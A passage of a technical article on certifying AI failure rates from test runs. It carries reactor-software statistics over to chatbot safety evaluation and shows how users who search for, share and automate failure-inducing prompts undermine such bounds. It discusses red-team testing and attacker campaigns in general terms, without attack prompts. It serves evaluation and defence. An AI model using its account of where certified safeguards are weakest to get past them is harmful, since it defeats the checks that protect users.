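# Statistically certified failure rates when users search for failures, share prompts and automate attacks

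## How a failure rate is certified from test runs

A certified failure rate is an upper limit on how often a system fails. Engineers calculate it from test runs and state it with a level of confidence. For example, they might certify with 99% confidence that a reactor's shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. Safety engineers have worked on such figures for software since the 1970s. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots and other generative AI models, whose developers may want to know how often a model gives output that its safeguards should have stopped.

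The calculation depends on the assumption that the test inputs are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, and that inputs in later use come from the same distribution. Users of a public AI model can violate this assumption when they search for inputs that make the model fail, share the ones they find, or automate the search. How reliable the certified rate remains depends on which part of the assumption fails, and this can be worked out from the calculation.

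### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a tester puts N inputs to a system and sees no failure. The failure rate q, meaning the probability that the system fails on one input drawn from a stated distribution, may still be above zero. (Safety engineers call q the probability of failure on demand.) If the draws are independent, each run succeeds with probability 1 − q and all N succeed with probability (1 − q)^N. The tester picks a small number α, the risk of being fooled that they will tolerate, and finds the rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

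(1 − q)^N = α, which gives q = 1 − α^(1/N).

At any failure rate above q, a run without failures would have had a probability below α, so the tester rejects those rates and reports q as the upper bound, with confidence 1 − α. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) present the argument in this form in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* and trace it to the statisticians Neyman, Clopper and Pearson.

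For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so the bound simplifies to roughly ln(1/α)/N, which is cautious because it is slightly higher than the exact value. At 95% confidence ln(1/α) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after N clean runs, the rate is below about 3/N. At 99% the numerator is 4.6. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) uses the same two figures to show how many tests a claim requires. Claiming less than 1 failure in 10^x demands takes 3 × 10^x clean demands at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%, so reducing the claimed rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many tests.

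The textbook case is showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, for which the usual figure in the literature is 4,602 tests without a failure. Solving 0.999^N = 0.01 gives N = 4,602.9, so strictly the classical method needs 4,603. The figure of 4,602 comes from a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as one extra test without a failure. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) point out this difference in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, and rightly treat it as unimportant.

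If the system fails r times in N runs, the tester asks instead at what rate r or fewer failures would have had probability α:

Σ (from j = 0 to r) C(N, j) q^j (1 − q)^(N − j) = α,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. The solution is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, and with r = 0 it reduces to the first equation. The price of a failure is easiest to see in the number of tests that the same claim then takes. These are Strigini and Littlewood's figures, raised by one to give the classical count:

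| Failures seen | Tests needed for "below 1 in 1,000" at 99% | Failures per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,636 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8,403 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 13,105 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 18,779 | 0.48 |

A tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 4,603 clean runs, sees a failure at run 3,000 and carries on to 6,636 has given a bad system a second chance to pass, which raises the overall risk of passing it above 1%. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a stricter practice for safety-critical software, in which the developer must find and remove the fault behind any failure. In the strictest regimes, the repaired program is treated as a new one and the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

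### What the 99% refers to

In the classical calculation, the confidence percentage describes how rarely the test procedure passes a bad system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence in a bound means software with a failure rate worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. So 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 1,000 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

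Suppose a firm submits 1,000 programs, all of which fail slightly more often than 1 time in 1,000. About ten will pass 4,603 tests without a failure. Those ten will be certified at 99% confidence despite being worse than certified, even though the procedure has worked as described. Calculating the probability that a particular system meets the certified rate requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief about the rate before any test. With a prior, the test result can be stated as a probability about that system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) state the 4,602-test case this way in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, with a 0.01 probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000. Engineers often treat the confidence level as this kind of probability. For most purposes this is harmless, since the numbers nearly coincide under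 a uniform prior, but it relies on a prior that nobody has defended.

A system with a certified bound on its failure rate may well fail in later use. Strigini and Littlewood, again starting from the uniform prior, calculate the chance of at least one failure after 4,602 failure-free tests: 1% in the next 46 demands, about 10% in the next 500, 18% in the next 1,000 and about 50% in the next 4,602. At a rate just under 1 in 1,000, a service that answers a million requests a day would have close to a thousand failures daily.

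All of this applies to one distribution of inputs, because a failure rate depends on both the system and the distribution. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in use, and the test profile is the distribution from which the tester drew. The same software can have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 under one profile and 1 in 10 under another, because the failure region, the set of inputs on which the software fails, has a different total probability under each.

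*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) models test runs as draws from an urn. Each ball stands for one run and carries the number of the input. It is white for a success and black for a failure, and common inputs appear on many balls. Someone who draws blindly, putting each ball back, can bound the share of black balls whatever the mix of inputs. The published test counts are therefore valid for any mix, contrary to a reliability expert whom Ladkin was answering, who had held that they are valid only when all inputs are equally likely. The bound applies only to the mix that was sampled, however. If somebody refills the urn with other proportions, the earlier draws give no bound on the new share of black balls.

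### Five conditions and a reactor

IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems, attaches conditions to a claim of this kind. Bishop and Povyakalo list five for systems that act only on rare demands:

1. The distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands in operation.
2. Test runs are statistically independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
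3. There is an adequate way to detect any failure that occurs.
4. The number of tests is greater than 100.
5. No failure occurs during the tests.

Their example of a system that can plausibly meet them is the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The software monitors temperature, pressure, neutron flux and other readings, and shuts the reactor down when they leave the safe range. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on it to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. By the formula above, 5,000 demands without a failure give a 99% bound of about 0.00092, slightly below the claimed rate.

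Independence is believable because the operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so the software starts each demand from the same state. Detection is easy because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. The last two conditions are met as a matter of course, because a claim at this level takes thousands of tests and a failure sends the developers back to correct the software and start again. The match between test and operation is the hardest of the five even here, because the number of tests for each type of incident has to be proportional to how often it happens, and some incidents are so rare that their frequency is an educated guess. Still, the demands come from physical events, such as burst pipes, whose frequency does not depend on how well the software handles them.

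According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the software was originally required to have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure based on the quality of the development process and analysis of the code, and the statistical tests came only after the reactor was licensed. The energy company EDF later proposed 50,000 tests at 99% confidence for the protection system at Hinkley Point C, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If the software passed all of them, the tests would support a failure rate just below 1 in 10,000.

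People disagree about whether much other software meets the conditions. When critics called the whole approach flawed, Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their counterexamples broke the model's constraints, which require independent trials with a constant chance of success. That is a sound defence of the mathematics, but anyone who wants to use the model must still show that the constraints hold for each system.

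### From a reactor to a generative model

For a generative model one test run has three steps. The tester draws a prompt from the test profile, the model samples an output, and a judge, either a person or another model, marks the output as acceptable or as a failure. The sampling step is new. Ordinary software started from a fixed state either fails on a given input or does not, whereas a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. So each prompt x has its own probability of failure f(x), and the failure rate is the average of these over the profile:

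q = Σ p(x) f(x),

where p(x) is the probability of drawing x. As long as the tester takes a fresh prompt and a fresh output for every run, each run is still a trial with the same probability q of failure, and the binomial bounds apply unchanged. Ladkin's urn paper treats a program with one random step by splitting it at that step into branches, and warns that the branches multiply hopelessly if there are many such steps. A language model takes one at nearly every word. That rules out following the branches, but a tester who only counts failures has no need to follow them.

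Some of these conditions carry over to language models better than others. Starting a new conversation with an empty context serves the same purpose as the reactor reset, provided the model keeps no memory between conversations. The certificate covers the whole configuration, including hidden instructions, sampling settings and filters. On the strict nuclear view, changing any of these creates a new, untested system.

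The judge is less reliable than a reactor trip signal. If it catches only a share O of the failures, Strigini and Littlewood replace q with Oq in the equation, which multiplies the bound by 1/O. With a judge that catches 80% of failures, 4,603 apparently clean runs support a bound of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. Someone has to measure O, though, and it may be lowest for the unfamiliar failures that matter most.

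The reactor analogy is hard to extend to prompts when matching the test profile to the profile of use, because physics doesn't determine how often each prompt occurs. A developer can sample from the logs of an earlier version, much as Strigini and Littlewood recommend replaying recorded inputs from a plant. But they also warned in 1997 that people put new software to uses its designers never foresaw, and that the reliability of even a word processor varies from one user to another. The average profile may not match that of any actual user.

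In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) discuss an operating system whose exact sequence of inputs from start-up to shut-down practically never recurs. They conclude that a bound on its failure rate calculated from its records would hold only if exactly the recorded inputs came up again. Taken literally, this would rule out certifying any language model, since long prompts hardly ever repeat word for word. This seems too strict, because the binomial argument requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and two random samples from one distribution need not share any members. Their objection still matters in practice, since the space of inputs is so vast that it is very hard to show that the two distributions are the same.

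### An invalid bound and an inapplicable one

The assumption about inputs can fail in two places, with different consequences.

If the test inputs are correlated, so that their outcomes tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is invalid even for the test profile. In an extreme case, a tester draws one prompt and runs it 4,603 times on a model that always answers it the same way, which amounts to a single test. A model that fails on 30% of the profile would pass 70% of the time, while the certificate puts the risk of passing such a model far below 1%. Real test sets are seldom so bad, but prompts generated from a few dozen templates have a milder form of the same problem. Strigini and Littlewood note that positive correlation among test outcomes makes the estimate optimistic.

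The other failure occurs when the tests are sound but the system is then used under a different profile. The draws were independent, the judge was good and the bound is correct for the test profile, but it doesn't apply to the new one. Ladkin's paper on critical software gives an example in which the profiles differ by a single input. The software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it no longer does its normal job. The operating records contain no instance of that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new installation, the software will fail occasionally, however many clean runs the records contain. Ladkin adds in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software failing almost continually. According to Strigini and Littlewood, a rate estimated with the wrong profile can in theory take any value between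 0 and 1.

Invalid and inapplicable bounds also need different remedies. A tester can fix an invalid bound by drawing better samples or giving correlated samples less weight. Running more tests from the same profile only tightens an inapplicable bound around the wrong quantity.

Searching for failures, sharing them and automating the search all happen after the tests, so a sound bound stays valid for the profile that was tested but no longer applies to how the system is used. A user who searches makes failure-causing prompts more likely, and if each new prompt depends on the last reply, that user's prompts are no longer independent draws from any fixed profile. Sharing changes the profile of a whole population, because a prompt that one person found with difficulty becomes a common input. It also clusters failures in time, so even a correct average rate would be a poor guide to the worst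 day. With automation, a program can make more attempts in an afternoon than there were tests behind the certificate.

These habits can invalidate the bound itself in one way, through the next test set. A test set built from user logs will contain many copies of shared prompts, and one that includes the output of an attack program will contain long runs of near-variants. If the developer counts each of these as an independent draw, the new bound is invalid for the same reason as the one from templates.

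When test runs depend on each other, Strigini and Littlewood advise enlarging the unit of testing, for example by treating a whole space mission as one run. The equivalent here would be to count an attacker's entire campaign, including all retries and adjustments, as one test. Campaigns could then conceivably be independent, provided the attackers do not talk to each other. But to support a claim that fewer than 1 campaign in 1,000 succeeds, testers would need 4,603 campaigns with no successes, run by attackers drawn at random from the population that will later attack the system.

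## Theory: what correlated inputs do to the bound

Suppose a tester writes 100 templates for harmful requests, has a program turn each one into 30 paraphrases, and tests a model on the resulting 3,000 prompts without finding a failure. The rule of three, which assumes independent outcomes, gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This bound is too low because a model that refuses one paraphrase of a template will usually refuse the others. The size of the error depends mainly on how strongly outcomes within a template are correlated.

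### Counting the tests that count

A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the paraphrases of one template. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same cluster. At ρ = 0 the paraphrases fail independently, and at ρ = 1 they all fail or all pass.

Take N runs in clusters of m and consider the variance of the number of failures. Each run contributes q(1 − q). Each run also has m − 1 partners in its cluster, and each partner adds a covariance of ρq(1 − q). The total is

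Nq(1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would measure the failure rate equally precisely. When clusters are large, even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* discusses surveys of 30 clusters with 30 observations each, where a ρ of only 0.034 gives a design effect of 2 and so halves the effective sample size.

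If ρ is 0.5 for the paraphrases, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 prompts count as about 194 independent tests and the 95% bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The tester would need new templates to lower it much, because more paraphrases would hardly help. As m grows, each template's contribution approaches 1/ρ tests, here two, so even a million paraphrases of these 100 templates would count as no more than 200 tests.

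Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this correction to red-team prompts but warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a first approximation. The design effect describes a variance, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, this model gives a bound of about 0.75% for the example, half the figure above.

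The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about how failures are distributed across templates. The 1.5% applies to a model that, on any given template, either never fails or fails on about half of the paraphrases. Thirty paraphrases would almost certainly expose a bad template, so the tester has in effect checked 100 templates once each. This supports the claim that fewer than 3% of templates are bad, and since a bad one fails half the time, the bound is 1.5%. Under the beta-binomial model, many templates have low but nonzero failure rates, and for those each extra paraphrase adds evidence. Both patterns have the same ρ, and a tester who cannot tell which applies should use the higher figure.

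### Why a clean run cannot supply ρ

The value of 0.5 was an assumption, and it cannot be checked using the 3,000 clean runs. The usual method, used in an Australian study of visits to general practitioners, *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, is to estimate the variance once accounting for clusters and once as if the sample were simple and random, then calculate ρ from the ratio. When every outcome is a pass, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. The tester therefore cannot distinguish a model whose rare failures are spread across all templates from one that fails on every paraphrase of a few templates the test did not include. As Kaur notes, for a given failure rate a clean run is more likely when outcomes are clustered, so the absence of failures is not evidence of a low ρ.

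The value of ρ has to come from outside the test. A tester could estimate it on an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each template as one independent test. With 100 templates, the worst-case assumption gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

Measurements on other tasks suggest that a ρ of 0.5 is not extreme. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models ρ averaged 0.90, which made the benchmark equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whether models name particular people, repeated runs of the same prompt had a ρ of 0.258, which reduced 2,400 runs to an effective 407. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same item ten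 times. The ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and for the most correlated model, doubling them to twenty raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123. When certification relies on a model as the judge, asking it again therefore does little to catch the failures it missed. However, none of these studies measured rare safety failures, and ρ can differ a good deal between common and rare outcomes.

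*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It uses attack prompts from Garak, an open-source tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and infers the clusters and how many there are from the data. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The tests covered only two small models and a few kinds of attack, so this range may not apply to other test sets.

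Llewellyn and colleagues also change what the estimate refers to by giving every cluster equal weight, so a trick that appears in fifty variants counts no more than one that appears once. On one set of prompts, this lowered the estimated rate for one model from 31% to about 25%. Equal weights are reasonable if the number of variants reflects only the habits of whoever wrote the benchmark. But a bound calculated with them applies to a new test profile, in which all clusters are equally common.

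### Error bars for model evaluations

Until recently, developers seldom reported statistical uncertainty for model evaluations, let alone adjusted it for clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. This adds to the ordinary formula, for every pair of questions in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the mean score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The factor was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. Miller also recommends averaging repeated answers to the same question first, rather than pooling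 them as separate draws. A software library, *evalci* (2026), implements these calculations for tables of evaluation results.

In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because it includes the chance involved in which questions were chosen for the benchmark. A certified failure rate is a claim about the wider population. Running the same 3,000 prompts many more times would measure the model's behaviour on those prompts very precisely but still leave uncertainty about other prompts. NIST recommends mixed models, which split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, and asks evaluators to disclose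 the assumptions of whatever statistical model they use.

Clustered standard errors can't give a useful bound for a run without failures, because every outcome equals the mean and the error bar has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises intervals based on the normal distribution partly for this reason. In its simulations of small clustered test sets with known success rates, intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true rate less often than they should. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters contained it as often as they should at every sample size tested. That model also gives a usable bound after a run without failures, but the bound then depends heavily on the prior for the strength of the clustering. Someone still has to justify a value for ρ, though the prior makes the assumption explicit.

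Many published results omit the data a reader needs to begin the correction. Kaur examined the report on Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report gives only the number of failing prompts. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%, but users face the failure rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the published figures. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad, so repeated responses to a prompt were neither independent nor identical.

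### Failures that follow one another

Failures can also cluster because of the order in which inputs arrive. A control program's sensor readings change gradually, so once they drift into the failure region they tend to stay there for a while. The program then fails several times in a row, which engineers call failure clustering. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list other causes: a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may worsen, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. A long conversation with a language model partly resembles both cases, because the model reads its own earlier replies before it writes the next.

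To represent this, Salako and Zhao use a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters. The failure rate is q, as before, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay at q, the probability of a failure after a success must be (1 − λ)q/(1 − q). The probability of n successes in a row is then

L = (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q)]^(n − 1).

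If λ = q, a failure does not make the next run more likely to fail, and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n. If λ is larger than q, failures come in bursts with long clean stretches between them. For small q, each clean run then counts as about 1 − λ of an independent one. The number of clean runs needed rises from 4,603 in the textbook case to about 9,200 if λ is 0.5 and about 46,000 if λ is 0.9.

At λ = 1 the term in square brackets equals 1, and L is 1 − q for any n, because the outcome of the first run determines the outcomes of all the others. A system that fails slightly more often than 1 time in 10,000 then passes any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999.

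### What a five per cent doubt does

An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor state only a few beliefs, such as a 5% chance that successive tests are positively correlated. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the required bound. They applied it to a protection system with a required failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and to assessors who initially had between 60% and 83% confidence that the system met it. When the assessors allowed a 5% chance of positive correlation, their confidence at first rose almost as fast as under independence. Then it lagged, peaked and fell towards zero, although every test had succeeded. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls this way if the assessor has any doubt at all about positive correlation. Doubt about negative correlation made no visible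 difference.

An example from their later paper makes it possible to put numbers on this. The assessor there begins with 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to know whether it is below 1 in 10,000. If 5% of the assessor's belief goes to positive correlation, the formula in Salako and Zhao gives:

| Tests, all successful | Confidence assuming independence | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
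|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The worst prior places the 5% on a system that just misses the required rate and has λ = 1. Such a system is as likely to pass a million tests as ten. Every other possibility the prior allows becomes less likely with each further success, including the good system, because even at 1 failure in 100,000, a million tests without a failure would be very unlikely. Eventually almost all the probability falls on the perfectly correlated system.

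The worst prior assumes that no system has a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which excludes the conclusion most people would draw from a million successes, that the rate is well below that. The result is therefore not a prediction that long clean runs come from bad software. Salako and Zhao give ordinary reasons why tests might succeed together: the inputs may all be easy, the program that generates them may systematically miss the failure region, or the judge may overlook failures. An assessor can rule these out only by examining how the tests were made and marked, not by running more tests of the same kind.

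The independence assumption sometimes does little harm. The table shows hardly any difference at 10,000 tests. Confidence also stops falling if the system might contain no faults, which is conceivable for a simple reactor protection system. If an assessor were 70% confident that it had none and had a 5% doubt about correlation, their confidence would approach 93% as successes accumulated. A few early failures can also help, because a record with both failures and successes is impossible at λ = 1. Confidence can then approach certainty if the assessor's initial doubts were modest, but each failure greatly increases the number of successes required.

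The effect of doubting independence can change abruptly. Salako and Zhao calculate 99% bounds on the failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure. For a system that cannot be free of faults, the bound is 0.000047 under independence, but a 0.35% doubt about independence raises it to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Salako and Zhao therefore advise checking each case separately. A language model belongs with the unfavourable cases, because hardly anyone would claim that it has no failure region. However, its testers usually see some failures, from which they can learn how failures cluster.

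The Klotz model is deliberately simple. The chance of failure depends only on the outcome of the previous run, so the model doesn't capture the correlation that arises when a prompt is reused a week later. A single constant λ governs streaks of both failures and successes, and all failures count equally. Most importantly, the model assumes that the overall failure rate is constant. Someone who learns from each refusal how to word the next attempt violates this assumption by changing the rate over time. When the rate changes, Salako and Zhao recommend calculating the probability of future failure-free operation instead of a failure rate.

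### A million queries, copied and uncopied

Correlation has a different effect in deployment, where it changes the variance of the number of failures but not the expected number. Suppose a bound is sound, the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 under the operational profile, and a service receives a million queries in a day. The expected number of failures is 100 even if the queries are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not its terms depend on each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves both results for repeated answers from a language model and shows that the variance grows by the design effect.

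With a million independent queries a day, the daily number of failures has a standard deviation of 10. Nearly every day has between 80 and 120 failures, and a day with none is practically impossible.

Now suppose that the million queries consist of 1,000 distinct prompts, drawn independently from the same profile, each of which 1,000 people happen to send. The model treats all copies alike. Each distinct prompt is a failing one with probability 1 in 10,000, so the chance that none of them fails is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Otherwise, at least one fails for everybody who sends it:

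| | Independent queries | 1,000 prompts, each sent 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 316 |
| Chance of no failures | practically zero | 90% |
| Chance of 1,000 or more | practically zero | 10% |

The certified rate is correct in both columns, but a team that can handle 150 incidents a day will cope with the first service indefinitely and be overwhelmed by the second about every ten days.

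The example also shows how much too low a bound can be when a test set taken from user logs counts every copy. On nine days out of ten the operator sees a million queries with no failures, and the rule of three would give a bound of 3 in a million, when the true rate is 33 times higher. Counting only distinct prompts gives a bound of 3 in 1,000, which is much looser but valid.

A real model can fail on one copy of a prompt and not on another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent fixed prompts to models repeatedly, and some failures appeared only after several repetitions. This variation weakens the correlation between copies. If 1 prompt in 5,000 fails half the time and the others never fail, the average rate is still 1 in 10,000 and ρ for copies is 0.5. The chance of a day without failures is then 82%, and each bad prompt in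 circulation causes about 500 failures. If every prompt had the same small chance of failing, results for copies would be no more correlated than results for fresh prompts, and the independent column would apply again.

A prompt that passed its test may therefore still fail when many people send it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls this a hidden failure. A prompt that fails 1 time in 1,000 will almost always pass a single test, but if 1,000 people send it, it has a 63% chance of failing for at least one of them.

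In all these examples, people copied prompts without regard to the outcome, so failing prompts got no more copies than the rest, which is why the average stayed at 100. When people share a prompt because it caused a failure, failing prompts get more copies and the expected number of failures rises. Suppose there are a million distinct prompts, 100 of which fail, and users send each of those 100 another 1,000 times. The day's failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 9%. No adjustment for correlation can account for this increase in the mean.

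## Theory: how far the rate can move when users choose the inputs

When users sent each of 100 failing prompts another 1,000 times, the failure rate rose from 0.01% to about 9%. Each failing prompt went from 1 query in a million to 1,001 in 1.1 million, so it became about 910 times as likely, and the failure rate rose by the same factor. This was the largest possible increase, because changing the mix of inputs can't multiply the failure rate by more than the largest factor by which any input's probability grows.

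### The L-fold limit

Write p̂(x) for the probability of input x in the test profile and p(x) for its probability in use. Suppose that no input becomes more than L times as likely in use as in testing, so that p(x) ≤ L p̂(x) for every x. The failure rate in use is then

Σ p(x) f(x) ≤ L × Σ p̂(x) f(x) = Lq,

where f(x) is again the probability that the model fails on x, and q is the failure rate under the test profile. If L is 10, a certified rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 1,000. The confidence level stays the same, because this step involves no chance.

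Nobody can lower the limit without knowing something about where the failures lie. Information theorists call the logarithm of the smallest possible L the Rényi divergence of order infinity. According to *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), this divergence is also the logarithm of the largest factor by which the probability of any set of inputs can grow. If the failure region is the set whose probability grows most, the failure rate rises by the full factor. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) extends the result from sets to averages of any non-negative function, which covers a model that fails on a prompt only some of the time.

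If users send an input that had zero probability in the test profile, the divergence is infinite (*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, 2012) and no longer limits the failure rate. The rate can then reach 1 if every user sends the same prompt and the model always fails on it.

For a chatbot, an L calculated prompt by prompt is so large that it is almost as useless as an infinite one. A particular prompt of 100 words might have a probability of 1 in 10^50 under a realistic test profile. If that prompt makes up one in a million queries from real users, L is at least 10^44.

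How close the rate comes to the limit depends on who changes the mix. *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's essay on the protocols that computers use to identify each other, says that most engineers program "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by accident, while designers of security protocols program "Satan's computer". This is a network controlled by an opponent, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* likewise distinguishes software that withstands random faults from software that withstands someone trying to make it fail.

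An accidental change of profile, such as a wave of new customers, is unrelated to where the failures are, so it may lower the rate as easily as raise it. The rate will seldom reach the limit Lq this way. An opponent who knows some failures puts all the added weight on the failure region, so Lq is then a reasonable forecast.

### Classes of demand

Grouping inputs into classes gives a smaller factor, because a class's share of the inputs grows by less than the share of the member that grew most. Bishop and Povyakalo derive the resulting bound for systems such as a reactor's protection software, where each class is a type of incident. Class i has n_i of the N tests, all successful. Its share of the tests is p̂_i = n_i/N, its share of the demands in use is p_i, and its failure rate q_i is unknown.

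The probability of a clean run is the product of (1 − q_i)^(n_i) over all the classes. As in the ordinary calculation, the tester keeps every combination of class failure rates that gives this product a value of at least α, and then looks among them for the combination with the highest overall rate Σ p_i q_i. With m classes there are 2^m − 1 candidate solutions, so Bishop and Povyakalo replace (1 − q_i)^(n_i) by e^(−n_i q_i). This is never smaller, which keeps the result on the cautious side. The condition becomes

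Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/α).

This is like a fixed budget of ln(1/α). A failure rate of q_i in class i uses up n_i q_i of the budget and adds p_i q_i to the overall rate. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the highest ratio of p_i to n_i, and the bound is

max(p_i/n_i) × ln(1/α) = S × ln(1/α)/N, where S = max(p_i/p̂_i).

The scale factor S is L applied to classes, and it does not depend on the confidence level. Dividing N by S gives the number of tests that remain relevant, as if the tester had discarded surplus tests in the other classes until the rest matched the new profile. The formula overstates the bound when the worst class has very few tests, because it may then assume a failure rate above 1 for that class. Five tests in that class are enough to avoid this at 99% confidence.

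Bishop and Povyakalo's worked example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of use after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

The 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.001 while use matches the tests. Suppose 10% of use then moves from class 5 to class 3, which makes class 3 51 times as common as it was in the tests. The formula now gives a bound of 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. Class 3 had only six tests, and six tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%. Since class 3 now makes up 10.2% of use, the bound on the overall rate is 39% of 10.2%, or 0.040. The other 2,994 tests don't reduce this figure. An earlier formula, by Ehrenberger, gives about 0.002 for the same case, a twentieth of the exact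 bound.

A tester who anticipates the shift can offset it with few extra tests. To allow for a class growing by a share Δp of all use, the tester adds N × Δp tests to it, here 300. With 306 tests in class 3, the shift in the table no longer raises the bound. The bound would now rise most if the extra 10% of use went to class 1, reaching about 0.0022 according to Bishop and Povyakalo (their formula gives 0.0023). Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the original bound for any profile in which no class gains more than 10 percentage points.

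The same arithmetic covers an opponent who can send every prompt into one class. Each class then needs as many tests as if it were the only one, roughly 4,600 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If prompts came in 50 fixed classes, a developer could run about 230,000 automated tests on a chatbot and certify a rate that held whichever classes users chose.

### Padding when the classes are open-ended

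This padding depends on two conditions that a nuclear engineer can often meet but a chatbot's developer cannot. One is that the list of classes is complete, and prompts don't come in fixed classes. Tests put no limit on the failure rate of a class they don't cover, so in the worst case it fails every time. If 10% of use moves to an untested kind of prompt, such as an unfamiliar cipher, the bound rises to at least 10%, however many tests there were of other kinds.

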